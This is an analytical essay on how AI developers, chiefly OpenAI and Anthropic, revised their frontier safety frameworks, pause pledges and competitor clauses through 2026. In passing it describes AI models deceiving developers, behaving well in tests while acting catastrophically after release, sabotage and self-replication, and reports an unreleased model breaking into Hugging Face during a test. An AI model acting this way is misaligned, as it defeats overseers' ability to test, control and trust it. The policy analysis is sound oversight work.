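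Anthropic's case is much smaller, and the public knows about it only because Anthropic disclosed it. When the company revised its Responsible Scaling Policy in October 2024, it also reported a small number of failures to fully follow the first version. It had completed one set of evaluations three days late. In some other cases, its testers might have got slightly better performance out of a model with standard techniques, so the tests may have understated what the model could do. Anthropic judged that each lapse had posed minimal risk at most.

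A three-day delay is trivial. The second admission seems more important, since a weak test can miss a dangerous ability altogether, while a slightly late one usually just detects it later. Anthropic's subsequent policy change matters more than either admission. The original policy required a new round of testing whenever the effective computing power behind a model had grown fourfold, and also every three months, to catch gains from fine-tuning and better tools. The new policy kept the fourfold trigger but extended the interval from three months to six.

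The longer interval can reasonably be defended. Good tests of whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon take weeks of expert work, and a team that must start again every three months may run quick, poor tests to finish on time. But a model's abilities can change a lot in six months without any new training run that would set off the other trigger. Anthropic had missed a deadline and responded partly by giving itself a later one. It did this openly and the original miss was tiny, so it would be an exaggeration to say it was escaping the rule. The same response would look much worse from a company that had been three months late.

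### Which companies were late

The companies competing hardest mostly met the Seoul deadline, which suggests that competition wasn't the main reason others missed it. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon all had frameworks on METR's first list. Of the signatories competing directly for the lead, only xAI was clearly late. The other companies missing from the list included IBM and Samsung, which weren't trying to build the world's most capable general model, and Inflection, which had lost its founders and most of its staff to Microsoft two months before it signed.

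This doesn't show that competition is harmless. Large companies have policy departments that can write a framework without slowing any training run, and Hermle and Leicht expected even profit-maximizers to publish one. On their view, competition should strain promises that use up something the company needs for its products, as OpenAI's computing pledge does. But one contested case is weak evidence, and Anthropic's three-day delay looks more like a scheduling problem than a commercial decision.

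A company may also be late for other, equally ordinary reasons, such as having too few staff, no longer caring about a pledge that carried no penalty, or concluding that its models weren't advanced enough for the pledge to matter. Each reason produces the same gap on METR's list.

A company can also meet a publication deadline with a framework that lacks what it promised. The Seoul commitments require each company to set thresholds for severe risk, yet METR found capability thresholds in only nine of the twelve frameworks published by December 2025. The frameworks from Naver, Cohere and NVIDIA had none, but METR still counts all three companies as having published. According to METR, Cohere's framework covers malware, child sexual exploitation, illegal discrimination and insecure code. These are real harms, but most other frameworks address weapons and loss of control.

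Even some of the more detailed documents allowed companies to do less than they described. In the version it published just before the Paris summit, Google said that its adoption of the framework's protocols might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones. Meta promised to protect its most dangerous models from theft only as far as was technically feasible and commercially practicable. Both companies met the deadline. Judged on timeliness, a developer that missed the summit but spent the spring of 2025 working out thresholds it was prepared to obey would have done worse than one that published a page of placeholders on 10 February.

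## Rewritten rules at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Meta

Most of the large developers have changed their frameworks since publishing them. When they announce a new version, they tend to describe what they added, so readers have to compare the old and new texts to find out what they removed.

A reader can compare two versions of a safety policy by matching each clause in the old version with whatever serves the same purpose in the new one, even if the company has moved or renamed it, and marking each change as stronger, weaker or unclear. The reader can then look for the company's reason in a change log or an announcement and check whether it explains that particular change.

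Rule changes are easy to mislabel as stricter or looser. Lowering a capability threshold makes a rule stricter, because safeguards are required sooner. A new definition can loosen a clause even if the clause's wording stays the same. Counting the changes in each direction doesn't help much, since one lost veto could matter more than ten new reporting duties.

### OpenAI's framework in 2023 and 2025

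OpenAI published its *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) on 18 December 2023 and replaced it with the *Preparedness Framework* (2025) on 15 April 2025. Both versions are public, and the newer one has a change log with twelve entries.

| Subject | December 2023 | April 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk levels | Low, Medium, High, Critical | High, Critical | Unclear |
| Releasing a model with High capability | Only if tests with safeguards in place put it at Medium or below | Only if safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk | Unclear |
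| High threshold for biological and chemical weapons | Helps people with basic training make a known weapon, or helps an expert develop a new one | Helps people with basic training make a known weapon | Weaker |
| Critical threshold for cyberattacks | Finds and exploits unknown flaws in all software | Finds and exploits them in many well-protected critical systems | Stronger |
| Models that copy themselves and survive unaided | A Critical capability, which could stop development | A topic for research, with no threshold | Weaker |
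| Misaligned models inside the company | One sentence, for Critical models | Safeguards before large-scale internal use, at High cyber capability | Stronger |
| Outside audits of test results | Required | At OpenAI's discretion | Weaker |
| Emergency drills | Recommended at least yearly | "Deprioritized" | Weaker |
| Final decision | Chief executive or delegate; the board can reverse it | The same | None |
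| Rivals' releases | No provision | Can justify lower safeguards | Weaker |

OpenAI said it dropped the Low and Medium levels because they "were not operationally involved" in its work. Yet in 2023, Medium was formally the highest level at which OpenAI could release a model. "Medium or below" means the same as "below High", so removing the labels changed little by itself. But readers could no longer see a model rise from Low to Medium, so they lost an early warning.

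OpenAI made a bigger change to how it decides whether a dangerous model is safe to release. In 2023 it planned to run the same dangerous-capability tests with and without safeguards. If the safeguards lowered the score to Medium, it could release the model. The rule was fairly clear to outsiders, but the test was bad because refusals can hide what a model is able to do. OpenAI called the approach "flawed" in its 2025 change log. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critic's close comparison of the two versions, agrees that the old approach was totally inadequate.

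OpenAI replaced the second round of tests with a Safeguards Report. Staff list the ways a model could cause severe harm once released, match each with the safeguards meant to prevent it, give evidence that those safeguards work, and estimate the risk that remains. The Safety Advisory Group, an internal committee, then judges whether the safeguards are sufficient.

This approach is better, but it's harder to check from outside. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) promised "stronger requirements" for what it means in practice to sufficiently minimize a risk. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* criticizes OpenAI for never stating how confident it must be that the safeguards work. The company lists possible safeguards and ways to test them, but warns that the list isn't definitive. Two people could therefore read the same Safeguards Report and disagree about whether to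 release the model, while both following the framework.

### Thresholds that moved in both directions

In 2023, OpenAI rated a model High if it enabled an expert to develop a new biological or chemical threat. It explained that even a weak new threat would be an early sign of catastrophic ones, against which vaccines and other defences might not exist. In the 2025 version of its framework, new threats count only at the Critical level, and only if they are highly dangerous. OpenAI also stopped rating a model Critical for helping anyone, even someone without basic training, make a known weapon.

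This may make little practical difference, since a model that can help experts invent new threats would probably also help novices with old ones. But OpenAI didn't mention either edit in the change log, so it gave no reason that anyone could assess.

The cyber threshold went the other way. OpenAI's 2023 wording for Critical included a model that could find and exploit previously unknown flaws "across all software projects", which is close to impossible to demonstrate. In 2025 it changed this to "many hardened real-world critical systems". A model can meet the new wording well before it meets the old one, so this is a real tightening, and OpenAI ended up applying it. In OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September 2026, the company rated its Astra model Critical because it could do this across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. Under the first half of the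 2023 definition, OpenAI could have argued that Astra fell short. (The other half, about planning and carrying out novel attacks, stayed almost the same.)

OpenAI split its old "model autonomy" category into pieces. The piece covering AI that improves AI kept its thresholds, but a High rating now requires only better security, whereas in 2023 a High rating for autonomy also blocked release until safeguards reduced the risk. OpenAI made the ability to replicate and survive without help a "Research Category", which means it studies the ability and may set thresholds later, because it considered the threat models not yet mature enough.

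OpenAI put nuclear and radiological weapons in the same group. It argued that the knowledge needed to build them is classified and that the material and equipment are hard to get, so it can't fully study the risk without government help. It also removed persuasion from the framework.

OpenAI based these moves on five criteria that a risk must meet before the company tracks it closely. The risk must be plausible, measurable, severe, "net new" (not already possible with the tools of 2021), and either instantaneous or irremediable. The criteria make OpenAI's choices easier to predict, but "measurable" is an odd requirement for a safety framework. A danger that nobody can test for yet may need more caution, but under this rule it gets less. OpenAI says it develops the missing tests through the Research Categories. The requirement that harm be instantaneous or irremediable also excludes damage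 that builds slowly and that people could undo with effort.

OpenAI also dropped its 2023 promise to keep searching for "unknown unknowns", meaning dangers that nobody had thought to list. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* doesn't object to the change, arguing that the promise never made sense and that OpenAI had ignored it. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* finds that the omission is common, with most companies committing to almost nothing on identifying new risks.

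Some of what OpenAI took out in 2025 returned on 28 May 2026, when the company published a Frontier Governance Framework (OpenAI, 2026) to explain how its practices meet California's SB 53 and the European Union's code of practice. The new framework covers harmful manipulation, loss of control, and nuclear and radiological risks alongside biological ones. OpenAI says the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation", so it now has two frameworks with different lists of risks, and the longer list is in the one it wrote with regulators in mind.

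### Safeguards against the model itself

The 2023 framework mainly addressed people misusing a model after its release. In 2025 OpenAI added protections against a misaligned model, one that pursues aims its developers didn't intend. OpenAI now requires such protections before large numbers of its staff use a model that reaches High in cybersecurity. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* counts this as a big improvement on the 2023 framework, which had one sentence on misalignment.

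OpenAI can argue that a model lacks the ability to act alone, that its values are good, that it reliably follows instructions, that monitors would catch it, or that it has no access to anything dangerous. One or more of these claims must cover every plausible route to severe harm. Evidence of good values can include red-teaming, in which testers try to provoke bad behaviour, and the record of earlier models. The critic objects that a model trying to subvert its safeguards could behave well in every test and take a catastrophic action only rarely, after release. Observing good behaviour can't rule that out, and OpenAI doesn't discuss the possibility in this part of the framework.

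### Audits and the final say

In 2023 OpenAI promised that independent third parties "will" audit its evaluations, by reproducing results or reviewing methods. Two worked examples in the same document left room for exceptions, because they assumed that OpenAI could find qualified auditors. Under the 2025 version, OpenAI works with outside evaluators if it decides that a release warrants deeper testing, and only "when available and feasible".

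*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* calls the new wording "weaker but more honest", because in its author's view OpenAI never kept the original promise. Both descriptions seem right if the author's facts are correct. Comparing texts is flawed here because it makes a company look worse for deleting a promise it had been breaking than for leaving it in place. The change log doesn't mention the audits either, though it does report the end of regular emergency drills, which OpenAI replaced with continuous attempts to break its own safeguards.

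OpenAI's chief executive could overrule the Safety Advisory Group under the first version of the Preparedness Framework, and the 2025 version kept that power. In both versions, he or someone he chooses makes the final decision and can act without the group, which cannot "filibuster", but the board can reverse him.

OpenAI also made smaller changes to the board's oversight. In 2023 the board was to receive documents "without needing to proactively ask", along with a monthly report on risks. In 2025 OpenAI gave the task to the board's Safety and Security Committee, which gets "visibility into processes" and can demand reports. The committee could therefore miss a risk it doesn't know to ask about. OpenAI also stopped promising to consult the board about who sits on the advisory group. But employees gained the right to request a summary of test results, and OpenAI promised to investigate reports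 that it had broken the framework.

The 2023 framework made a Preparedness team responsible for the monthly reports and described its duties at length. The 2025 framework doesn't name the team. In August 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) covered a Financial Times report that OpenAI had disbanded the team in July. OpenAI disputed the report and said the team remained. Even if the report was right, disbanding the team would not have broken the 2025 framework, which was then in force, though it would have broken the 2023 one.

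### How much of this was competition?

OpenAI gave several reasons for the 2025 revision. It expected its models to become dangerous soon, so it needed safeguards as well as tests. It had learned from its own experience and from other companies. It was also releasing better models more often and wanted automated tests that could keep up.

Only one of the twelve entries in the change log, the one on rivals' releases, depends on what competitors do. Competition may have indirectly led to the faster release schedule, but OpenAI attributed it to advances in reasoning models, which can improve without a large new training run. The two texts alone don't show which explanation matters more.

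The rewritten rules show companies copying each other, for better and worse. OpenAI acknowledged in footnotes that its two kinds of report parallel those in Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, and that its five criteria for deciding which risks to track came partly from Meta's framework. The reports are a small piece of evidence for a race to the top, since OpenAI adopted a demanding procedure that a rival had introduced. The criteria, however, gave OpenAI a reason to track fewer risks.

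### The rewrite announced in August 2026

OpenAI wrote in April 2025 that it expected to update the framework again before any model reached Critical. On 7 August 2026, it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could no longer rule out that Astra had reached that level. During a test a few weeks earlier, one of OpenAI's unreleased models had broken into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models.

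OpenAI published *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* on 18 August 2026. The company wrote that it "will evolve" the Preparedness Framework to cover safeguards across training and deployment, but gave no date. Constantin (2026) used a stronger verb than OpenAI had in the title *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, which probably led many readers to expect a new document.

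OpenAI doesn't appear to have published an update by late November. When it rated Astra Critical on 1 September, it linked to the April 2025 version, so it had not made the update it had expected to make first. On 28 September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* said the company was still "working on a framework to codify these practices". On 18 November, its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) described a staged process in which a model must pass one safety review before moving from research to internal use and another before release.

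The practices in these posts are mostly stricter than the 2025 framework. For its more capable models, OpenAI now monitors all reinforcement learning and testing that involves tools. Staff are expected to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false. OpenAI also trains frontier models without live internet access.

But a practice that exists only in a blog post is easier to drop quietly than a clause in a dated framework with a change log. The posts also leave some doubt about which rules still apply. Under the April 2025 framework, the Safety Advisory Group reviews every release in scope, but according to the November post, OpenAI's determinations "may be reviewed" with the group. This could be loose wording or a change in who must review a model before release, and only a new version of the framework would settle which.

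### Google DeepMind, xAI and Meta

Google DeepMind also weakened some commitments and strengthened others. In its first framework, from May 2024, it aimed to test its models after every sixfold increase in effective computing power and after every three months of fine-tuning progress. In the February 2025 version, it promised regular tests but gave no interval, so outsiders could no longer tell when one was overdue. That version also added a section on models that might deceive their developers. In September 2025, Google DeepMind added a threshold for harmful manipulation and extended its safety reviews to some large-scale internal uses of models that could speed up AI research.

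Google DeepMind started tracking manipulation about five months after OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion. The two companies compete for the same customers, so their opposite moves suggest that competition alone does not decide what stays in a framework.

xAI is harder to judge, because its first text was only a draft. By dropping the suggested test-score thresholds it weakened a proposal, not a rule in force, though anyone who had taken the draft as a sign of what was coming had reason to be disappointed.

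*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* similarly finds that some commitments across the industry have weakened over time "without clear justification", and that outsiders can't easily distinguish this from legitimate adaptation without change logs. OpenAI's example suggests that a log isn't enough if the company chooses which edits to include.

The main evidence that Meta weakened its commitments is the Future of Life Institute's charge of "moving the goalposts". According to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*, the reviewers meant that Meta, OpenAI and two other companies had weakened or eliminated commitments to pause development near specified danger thresholds. The institute has long campaigned for strong action on AI risk, and its panel includes prominent researchers who share that concern, so it helps to check the charge against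 the text of the commitments where possible.

OpenAI has weakened its pledge to pause development but has not eliminated it. In 2023 it promised to develop a model further only if safeguards kept its risk at High or below. In 2025 it promised to "halt further development" at Critical until it had specified adequate safeguards. Some dangerous abilities no longer trigger a pause, and OpenAI can now lower its required safeguards in response to a rival.

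### Competitor clauses

OpenAI's competitor clause applies when another developer releases a system with High or Critical capability and without comparable safeguards. OpenAI "could adjust accordingly the level of safeguards that we require" in the same area, on four conditions:

- It has rigorously confirmed that the rival's release happened and changed the risk.
- Its own adjustment does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
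- It publicly acknowledges the adjustment.
- It keeps its safeguards more protective than the rival's and shares information to support that claim.

METR's 2023 proposal was stricter about disclosure. A developer using the clause had to tell the authorities that its own scaling was no longer safe, while OpenAI only has to announce that it is making an adjustment. But OpenAI has to stay safer than its rival, which METR didn't require of developers.

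Under the 2025 framework, a rival's model could also affect a release without OpenAI invoking the clause or meeting its conditions. When the Safety Advisory Group decides whether a model's safeguards are sufficient, it considers, among other things, the "baseline risk from other deployments", meaning dangerous models that other companies have already released. That passage doesn't require OpenAI to announce that a rival's model influenced the decision.

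Other companies make the comparison differently. In its February 2025 text, Google reserved the right to make its protocols depend on what others adopt, and Anthropic's policy has an appendix on competitors. Meta built the comparison into its thresholds, which depend on whether a model would "uniquely" enable a catastrophic attack. If a rival's model already enables the same attack, Meta's model doesn't uniquely enable it, so Meta doesn't need a separate clause about competitors.

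*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* warns that measuring risk relative to competitors could let standards decline across the industry. Suppose Heron's developer and two rivals all allow a new model's yearly chance of causing a catastrophe to be at most 0.1 percentage points higher than that of the riskiest model already available. If that model's risk is 0.1%, Heron can be released at 0.2%. The first rival can then compare its model with Heron and release it at 0.3%, and the second can follow at 0.4%.

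If each company releases four models a year and every model adds the full 0.1 percentage points allowed, the risk after twelve releases is 1.3%, thirteen times the starting level. Each company can still truthfully report that its latest model added only 0.1 points. If the companies had all kept comparing new models with the original, no model could have gone above 0.2%.

OpenAI's conditions would slow a race to weaken safeguards. If a rival's safeguards stopped 60% of dangerous requests and OpenAI normally required 95%, OpenAI could go down to 65% and still be more protective, but it couldn't go below 60% unless the rival did. Companies with this rule would end up just above the least careful developer instead of undercutting one another. That is better than an unlimited decline, but it lets the least careful developer set the level for everyone.

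The condition about overall risk should rule out most of these cuts, but it depends on the word "meaningfully", which OpenAI doesn't define, and on a baseline that isn't fixed. If the company compares each adjustment with the level of risk at the time, a series of small increases in risk could pass one at a time.

OpenAI avoids this problem in another part of the same document. For its High threshold for biological and chemical weapons, OpenAI compares a model's help with the tools available in 2021, however many dangerous models other companies have released since. A similar fixed date in the competitor clause, or a limit on the total of all adjustments, would stop small adjustments from adding up.

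There is still a good case for such a clause. If a rival has released a model with no safeguards that is as useful to an attacker as Heron, strict filters on Heron would protect hardly anyone, because attackers would use the rival's model instead. The filters would still turn away vaccine researchers with legitimate questions. A company that kept them might also lose customers and influence to the developer that had caused the problem.

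*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* gives another reason to favor the clause. It expresses doubt that OpenAI will stay safer than its rivals, but argues that a public promise to do so, with evidence, is better than nothing. The clause could also make it easier for OpenAI to admit that its safeguards are inadequate. Without such a clause, a company might lower its standards without saying so.

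The argument about attackers switching models works only for misuse. When a model might escape its developer's control, a rival's dangerous model adds to the risk instead of replacing it. If two companies each run a model with an independent 1% chance of escaping, the chance that at least one escapes is 1.99%. A rival's carelessness is therefore no reason for a company to relax its own safeguards. But OpenAI's clause applies to a whole capability area, such as cybersecurity, and makes no exception for safeguards against the model itself.

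OpenAI didn't invoke the clause in its August 2026 post, and it tightened its controls that summer. In late November its chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, asked for rules that would apply to every developer. According to People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control*, they wanted companies to show that they had sufficient safeguards before passing each of a series of shared capability thresholds, so that developers who put safety first would not be at a disadvantage. They cited their own pause in September, which they acknowledged had hurt OpenAI competitively.

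## Anthropic's withdrawal of its pause pledge

Anthropic removed its pause pledge on 24 February 2026, when it published the third version of its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), whereas OpenAI weakened its pledge but kept one. Anthropic no longer promises to stop training or releasing models whenever its safeguards fall behind the models' abilities, and it gave the conduct of other developers as a main reason. The company, the person who led the rewrite and several employees all explained the change in public, so outsiders have more to check here than in any other case.

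### The promise of 2023

Anthropic's first policy grouped safeguards into AI Safety Levels, or ASLs. ASL-2 covered the models of the time, and ASL-3 required stricter safeguards for models that could, for example, help people make biological weapons. Anthropic left ASL-4 and higher levels largely undefined, hoping to specify them as it learned more.

Under this scheme, Anthropic promised to stop scaling, or to hold back new models, whenever its models were advancing faster than it could put the required safeguards in place. *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, quotes the pledge, which an Anthropic employee had once pointed out was in big bold type on the policy's second page. Press reports in 2026 made the promise sound stronger. Slashdot's *Anthropic Drops Flagship Safety Pledge*, which summarizes a TIME report, describes a pledge never to train a system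 without guaranteeing beforehand that its safety measures were adequate. Anthropic had promised to follow procedures it wrote itself, which is a much weaker commitment than a guarantee.

The policy also let Anthropic revise any part of it with its board's approval, and it included a clause about competitors. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by Williams and Freund for GovAI, an AI governance research organization, traces that clause through the policy's versions. In 2023 it covered only an "extreme emergency", such as a clearly bad actor scaling so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent. Under the second version, Anthropic might lower its safeguards if another developer passed a capability threshold, or was about to, without equivalent protections. Anthropic would then have to acknowledge how dangerous AI systems, including its own, had become and invest heavily in persuading the US government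 to act.

A close reading of the 2023 text showed that it could be changed. But by reserving an exit from its pause pledge for imminent catastrophe, Anthropic gave the impression that ordinary competition would not be enough reason to drop it.

### Three revisions before the rewrite

Anthropic issued version 2.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy on 15 October 2024. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) describes that revision in its changelog as more flexible but still keeping the commitment "not to train or deploy models unless we have implemented adequate safeguards".

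Some of the flexibility came from changes to the tests. Anthropic had planned to specify its tests in advance and have the board approve them. It now required its staff to argue, from the best evidence available at the time, that a model was far enough from each threshold. It also stopped treating a model's ability to survive and copy itself as an automatic trigger for stricter safeguards. It dropped a promise to protect ASL-2 models against distillation, in which an outsider trains a copycat model on the original's answers. But it added a threshold for models that can speed up AI research.

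One change resembles Anthropic's decision to lengthen its testing interval after running three days late. The 2023 policy called for a sixfold buffer, so that tests would give warning while a model was still well below a threshold. Anthropic (2026) admitted on its policy updates page that its tests in one domain had not been designed to establish that buffer. Version 2.0 dropped the fixed figure because, Anthropic said, nobody could yet predict the right buffer with confidence. That is probably true, but the same uncertainty existed when Anthropic chose the figure.

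In version 2.1, on 31 March 2025, Anthropic added a threshold for models that could substantially help a moderately resourced state's weapons programme. It also withdrew a commitment to define the tests for each safety level by the time it had models at the level below, saying that dangerous abilities don't emerge in distinct tiers.

Version 2.2 took effect on 14 May 2025, and Anthropic called it a minor revision. It amended a footnote about which potential model thieves ASL-3 security had to stop. The old footnote explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", meaning very capable employees working for a foreign government. The new one excluded all state-compromised insiders, and all sophisticated insiders whether or not a government was behind them.

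Eight days later, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4. *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments*, a critical post published that day, notes that the model was the first to trigger the company's ASL-3 protections, because evaluators found it might help novices build biological weapons.

Anthropic defended the footnote by arguing that the danger at this level comes from many people using an unguarded model, and that a trick that defeats the safeguards for everyone is more likely to cause this than theft, which few employees could carry out anyway. This is a reasonable estimate of the probabilities, but one employee who posted the weights online would also give everyone an unguarded model. The argument would have been just as strong in March, when Anthropic last revised the policy.

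Holden Karnofsky, who led the development of version 3.0, has since described confusion inside the company over what ASL-3 security meant. Some staff thought it had to stop even sophisticated employees with authorized access, which he considers unrealistic in the time they had. Others had a lower standard in mind, which he thinks Anthropic probably met. So Opus 4 complied with the rules in force on the day of its release, but it's unclear whether it would have complied with the rules from ten days earlier. The footnote is consistent with Anthropic either clarifying an ambiguous rule or weakening a requirement it couldn't meet.

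### What version 3.0 took out

Anthropic removed most of the old policy's structure in February 2026. It kept its existing ASL-3 protections but no longer sets out escalating safety levels for future models. Williams and Freund point out that Anthropic also dropped radiological and nuclear weapons from its list of risks without explanation.

Anthropic then divided what remained into two columns. The first lists what it plans to do regardless of its rivals, and the second lists what it thinks every frontier developer would have to do to keep catastrophic risk low. Anthropic says it "cannot commit to following" the second list on its own.

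| Dangerous ability | Anthropic's own plan | Its recommendation for the industry |
|---|---|---|
| Helping people with basic training make known chemical or biological weapons | Keep the ASL-3 protections or better | A strong argument that neither using nor stealing the model makes catastrophe significantly more likely |
| Helping expert-backed teams make far worse weapons | Extend protections of ASL-3 strength to more uses, and share policy ideas with governments | The same argument to a higher standard, probably with security against state attackers |
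| Sabotage by a model with wide access | Report on the models' abilities and tendencies, and on how the company monitors them | A strong argument that the model won't carry out sabotage that makes a later catastrophe more likely |
| Automating or greatly speeding up AI research | Pursue ambitious security projects, log all critical development work, test models for bad behaviour, publish reports with outside review | Strong arguments covering state-backed users, malicious insiders up to the chief executive, and models with dangerous goals |

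The gap between what Anthropic recommends and what it expects to do itself grows as the models become more dangerous. Anthropic expects to meet its recommendation for known weapons continuously, but for automated research it expects to lead the industry and says it can't guarantee any level of safety.

Version 3.0 also raised the threshold for automated research. Under the old policy, once a model could do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic, the company had to write an "affirmative case" explaining how it had reduced the risk of the model pursuing goals of its own. The only threshold in version 3.0 is the old policy's next one up, a model that could compress two years of AI progress into one.

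On 10 February, two weeks before the rewrite, Anthropic had announced that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross the lower threshold, but that ruling this out with confidence was becoming harder and its assessments were "more subjective than we would like". The retired rule was therefore close to applying, though it required a document, not a pause. Although the rule did not yet apply, Anthropic had already published something close to that document, a report on the model's potential for sabotage, to keep a promise it had made alongside an earlier model.

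### What Anthropic offered in exchange

One of two new instruments in version 3.0 is the Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of goals for security, alignment, safeguards and policy. Anthropic will grade its own progress on these goals, which it describes as "not hard commitments". It says it will try not to lower a goal merely because it failed to reach it. By 2 April it had met two goals by launching its security research projects and finishing an internal report on how different data retention policies could improve its safeguards. A company could do both in a few weeks, and getting better security from the projects will be harder.

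Karnofsky expects the Roadmap to motivate staff about as well as the old pledge did. In his experience, the pledge worked because everyone at the company knew that leadership had publicly declared a goal and that missing it would be embarrassing. Mowshowitz doubts that aspirations create the same fear of looking terrible. The best example of the old policy working gives his view some support, because it comes from a time when missing the target was supposed to delay a product. In its announcement, Anthropic (2026) credits the policy with pushing it to build better filters against weapons questions, and explains that the policy was meant to make such safeguards a requirement for launching a model.

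Anthropic will also publish a Risk Report every three to six months, covering all its public models and any internal models that pose significant extra risk. Unlike a system card, the report must include an assessment of the overall risk and the company's reasons for thinking the benefits justify it. Williams and Freund consider this a real advance, especially for internal models, and write that no other frontier company gives a structured explanation of its decisions to proceed.

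These reports also replace the old competitor clause. If Anthropic judges that industry-wide risk is high and goes ahead partly because its rivals are dangerous anyway, it must compare its safeguards with theirs, explain how the comparison affected its decision, and list what it did to warn the public and encourage regulation. If the comparison played a major role, the report needs approval from the board and from the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of outside trustees who can appoint some of Anthropic's directors. This keeps part of what METR asked for in 2023, but METR wanted a developer to exhaust the alternatives first, while Anthropic only has to describe whatever steps it took.

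Version 3.0 requires outside review only when a report covers a model past the automated-research threshold and its public version omits too much for readers to judge the conclusions. People inside Anthropic, or its trustees, decide whether these conditions are met. The terms of the reviews are good. Reviewers cannot have a financial stake in the company, they see a nearly complete report, and they can publish any criticism that doesn't reveal confidential details. Anthropic was already running pilot reviews before it had to. Williams and Freund still conclude that Anthropic will mostly be "grading its own homework".

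### Appendix A and the company next door

The promises to delay that survive are in an appendix on competitors, and they apply in two situations.

If Anthropic has or will soon have a model past the automated-research threshold, and clear evidence shows that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay development and release until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. This obligation ends when Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead. If instead it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, it will match or exceed their overall protection, and delay until it does.

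Anthropic also promises to make a significant effort to catch up when a rival adopts a clearly better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost, but it does not commit to delaying anything.

Suppose Heron's developer adopts this appendix and Heron is past the threshold. If both rivals are years behind, the developer must wait until Heron is safe. If both are close behind and careful, the developer must be as careful as they are. If both are close behind, but one is careful and the other reckless, the developer has no duty to wait. People worry most about this last case, and Anthropic describes it in explaining why it dropped the pledge.

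The appendix also lets Anthropic go ahead when it lacks evidence about its rivals, because neither duty to delay then takes effect. Anthropic concedes that it will often lack the information to tell whether a scenario applies, since rivals don't publish details of their unreleased models or their security. OpenAI's clause has the opposite default, because OpenAI must confirm that a rival has released a dangerous system before it lowers its own safeguards. Williams and Freund describe the same reversal within Anthropic's policy, which used to start from strict safeguards that the company could relax and now starts from weaker ones that it may strengthen.

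Karnofsky regards the appendix as a statement of intentions, with small benefits and small downsides. He thinks solving the coordination problem would take some other mechanism.

### Four more versions by July

Anthropic revised the policy again on 2 April, 29 April, 26 May and 8 July 2026. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026) replaced the phrase about compressing two years into one, which readers had found ambiguous. A model now crosses the threshold if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost, or if AI appears to have doubled the rate of progress. Doubling means making two normal years of progress in one. If computing power and algorithms each improve threefold in a normal year, the combined gain is ninefold, and doubled progress would be an 81-fold gain in a year.

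In the April version, Anthropic also added that it would "strongly consider" a pause even where the appendix doesn't require one. It had always been free to pause without a policy permitting it.

Version 3.2 strengthened outside checks by letting the Long-Term Benefit Trust request an external review and veto the choice of reviewers. Version 3.3 changed the threshold for new biological and chemical weapons. It lowered the required harm from far worse than COVID-19 to comparable to it, but raised the required capability from helping significantly to being able to stand in for one of a few hundred world-leading specialists through the whole process.

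Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) changed the research threshold again, this time raising it. Progress must now be double both the rate Anthropic would expect without AI's help and the fastest sustained rate it saw before AI contributed much. Suppose the old record was ninefold a year, and progress without AI would since have slowed to threefold. If AI brings it back up to ninefold, that is two years' progress in one, so the model meets that part of the April definition. Under the July definition, progress would have to reach 81-fold a year. Anthropic explains that it wants to catch runaway self-improvement, and that a constant pace isn't runaway. That aim is coherent, but the same threshold helps determine when outside review is compulsory and when the duties to delay apply, so raising it can postpone both.

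Version 3.4 also lets Anthropic share the complete Risk Report with as few as 200 employees, instead of all regular staff, as long as the rest get a lightly redacted copy. But Anthropic must now disclose each redaction in the public version.

### Would a lone pause have made things worse?

Anthropic mainly argues that the danger depends on all developers together. It says that if one stops to add safeguards while the others continue, those with the weakest protections set the pace, and the company that stopped loses its ability to do safety research and influence policy. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told TIME in an interview quoted by Futurism that it "wouldn't actually help anyone for us to stop training AI models", and that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing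 development*, the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had recently suggested that no company could slow down alone without help from regulators.

The formal models support part of Anthropic's argument. In Gan's model, a lab that slows down alone gives up a lot for a limited gain in safety. But the gain is still positive, whereas Anthropic argues that the world could end up less safe. That would require its rivals to be markedly more careless and its own presence at the frontier to do a lot of good. Anthropic may be right about both, but any developer with a high opinion of itself can say the same. The journalist Garrison Lovely, whom Mowshowitz quotes, objects that a company that thinks its presence improves the race can never decide to leave.

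Mowshowitz replies that the old competitor clause already covered a reckless rival, because it let Anthropic lower its safeguards once another developer was about to cross a threshold without them. The new policy lets Anthropic cross first, so long as others are close behind. "Competitors are blazing ahead" is a good argument for the old clause, but it doesn't explain why Anthropic needed a wider one. Anthropic concedes in the policy that the situation it fears "has not yet arisen".

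Anthropic attributes the change to a collective action problem, in which everyone would do better if they all held back. Karnofsky doesn't think the race is one, because he believes some companies close to the frontier would treat a rival's pause as an opportunity. He also says the revision was mainly meant to fix design flaws. The worst flaw, in his account, was that the policy seemed to require protection against state-backed thieves for models that Anthropic's leaders thought might well arrive within two years. He saw no way to achieve that in time without pausing, possibly for years.

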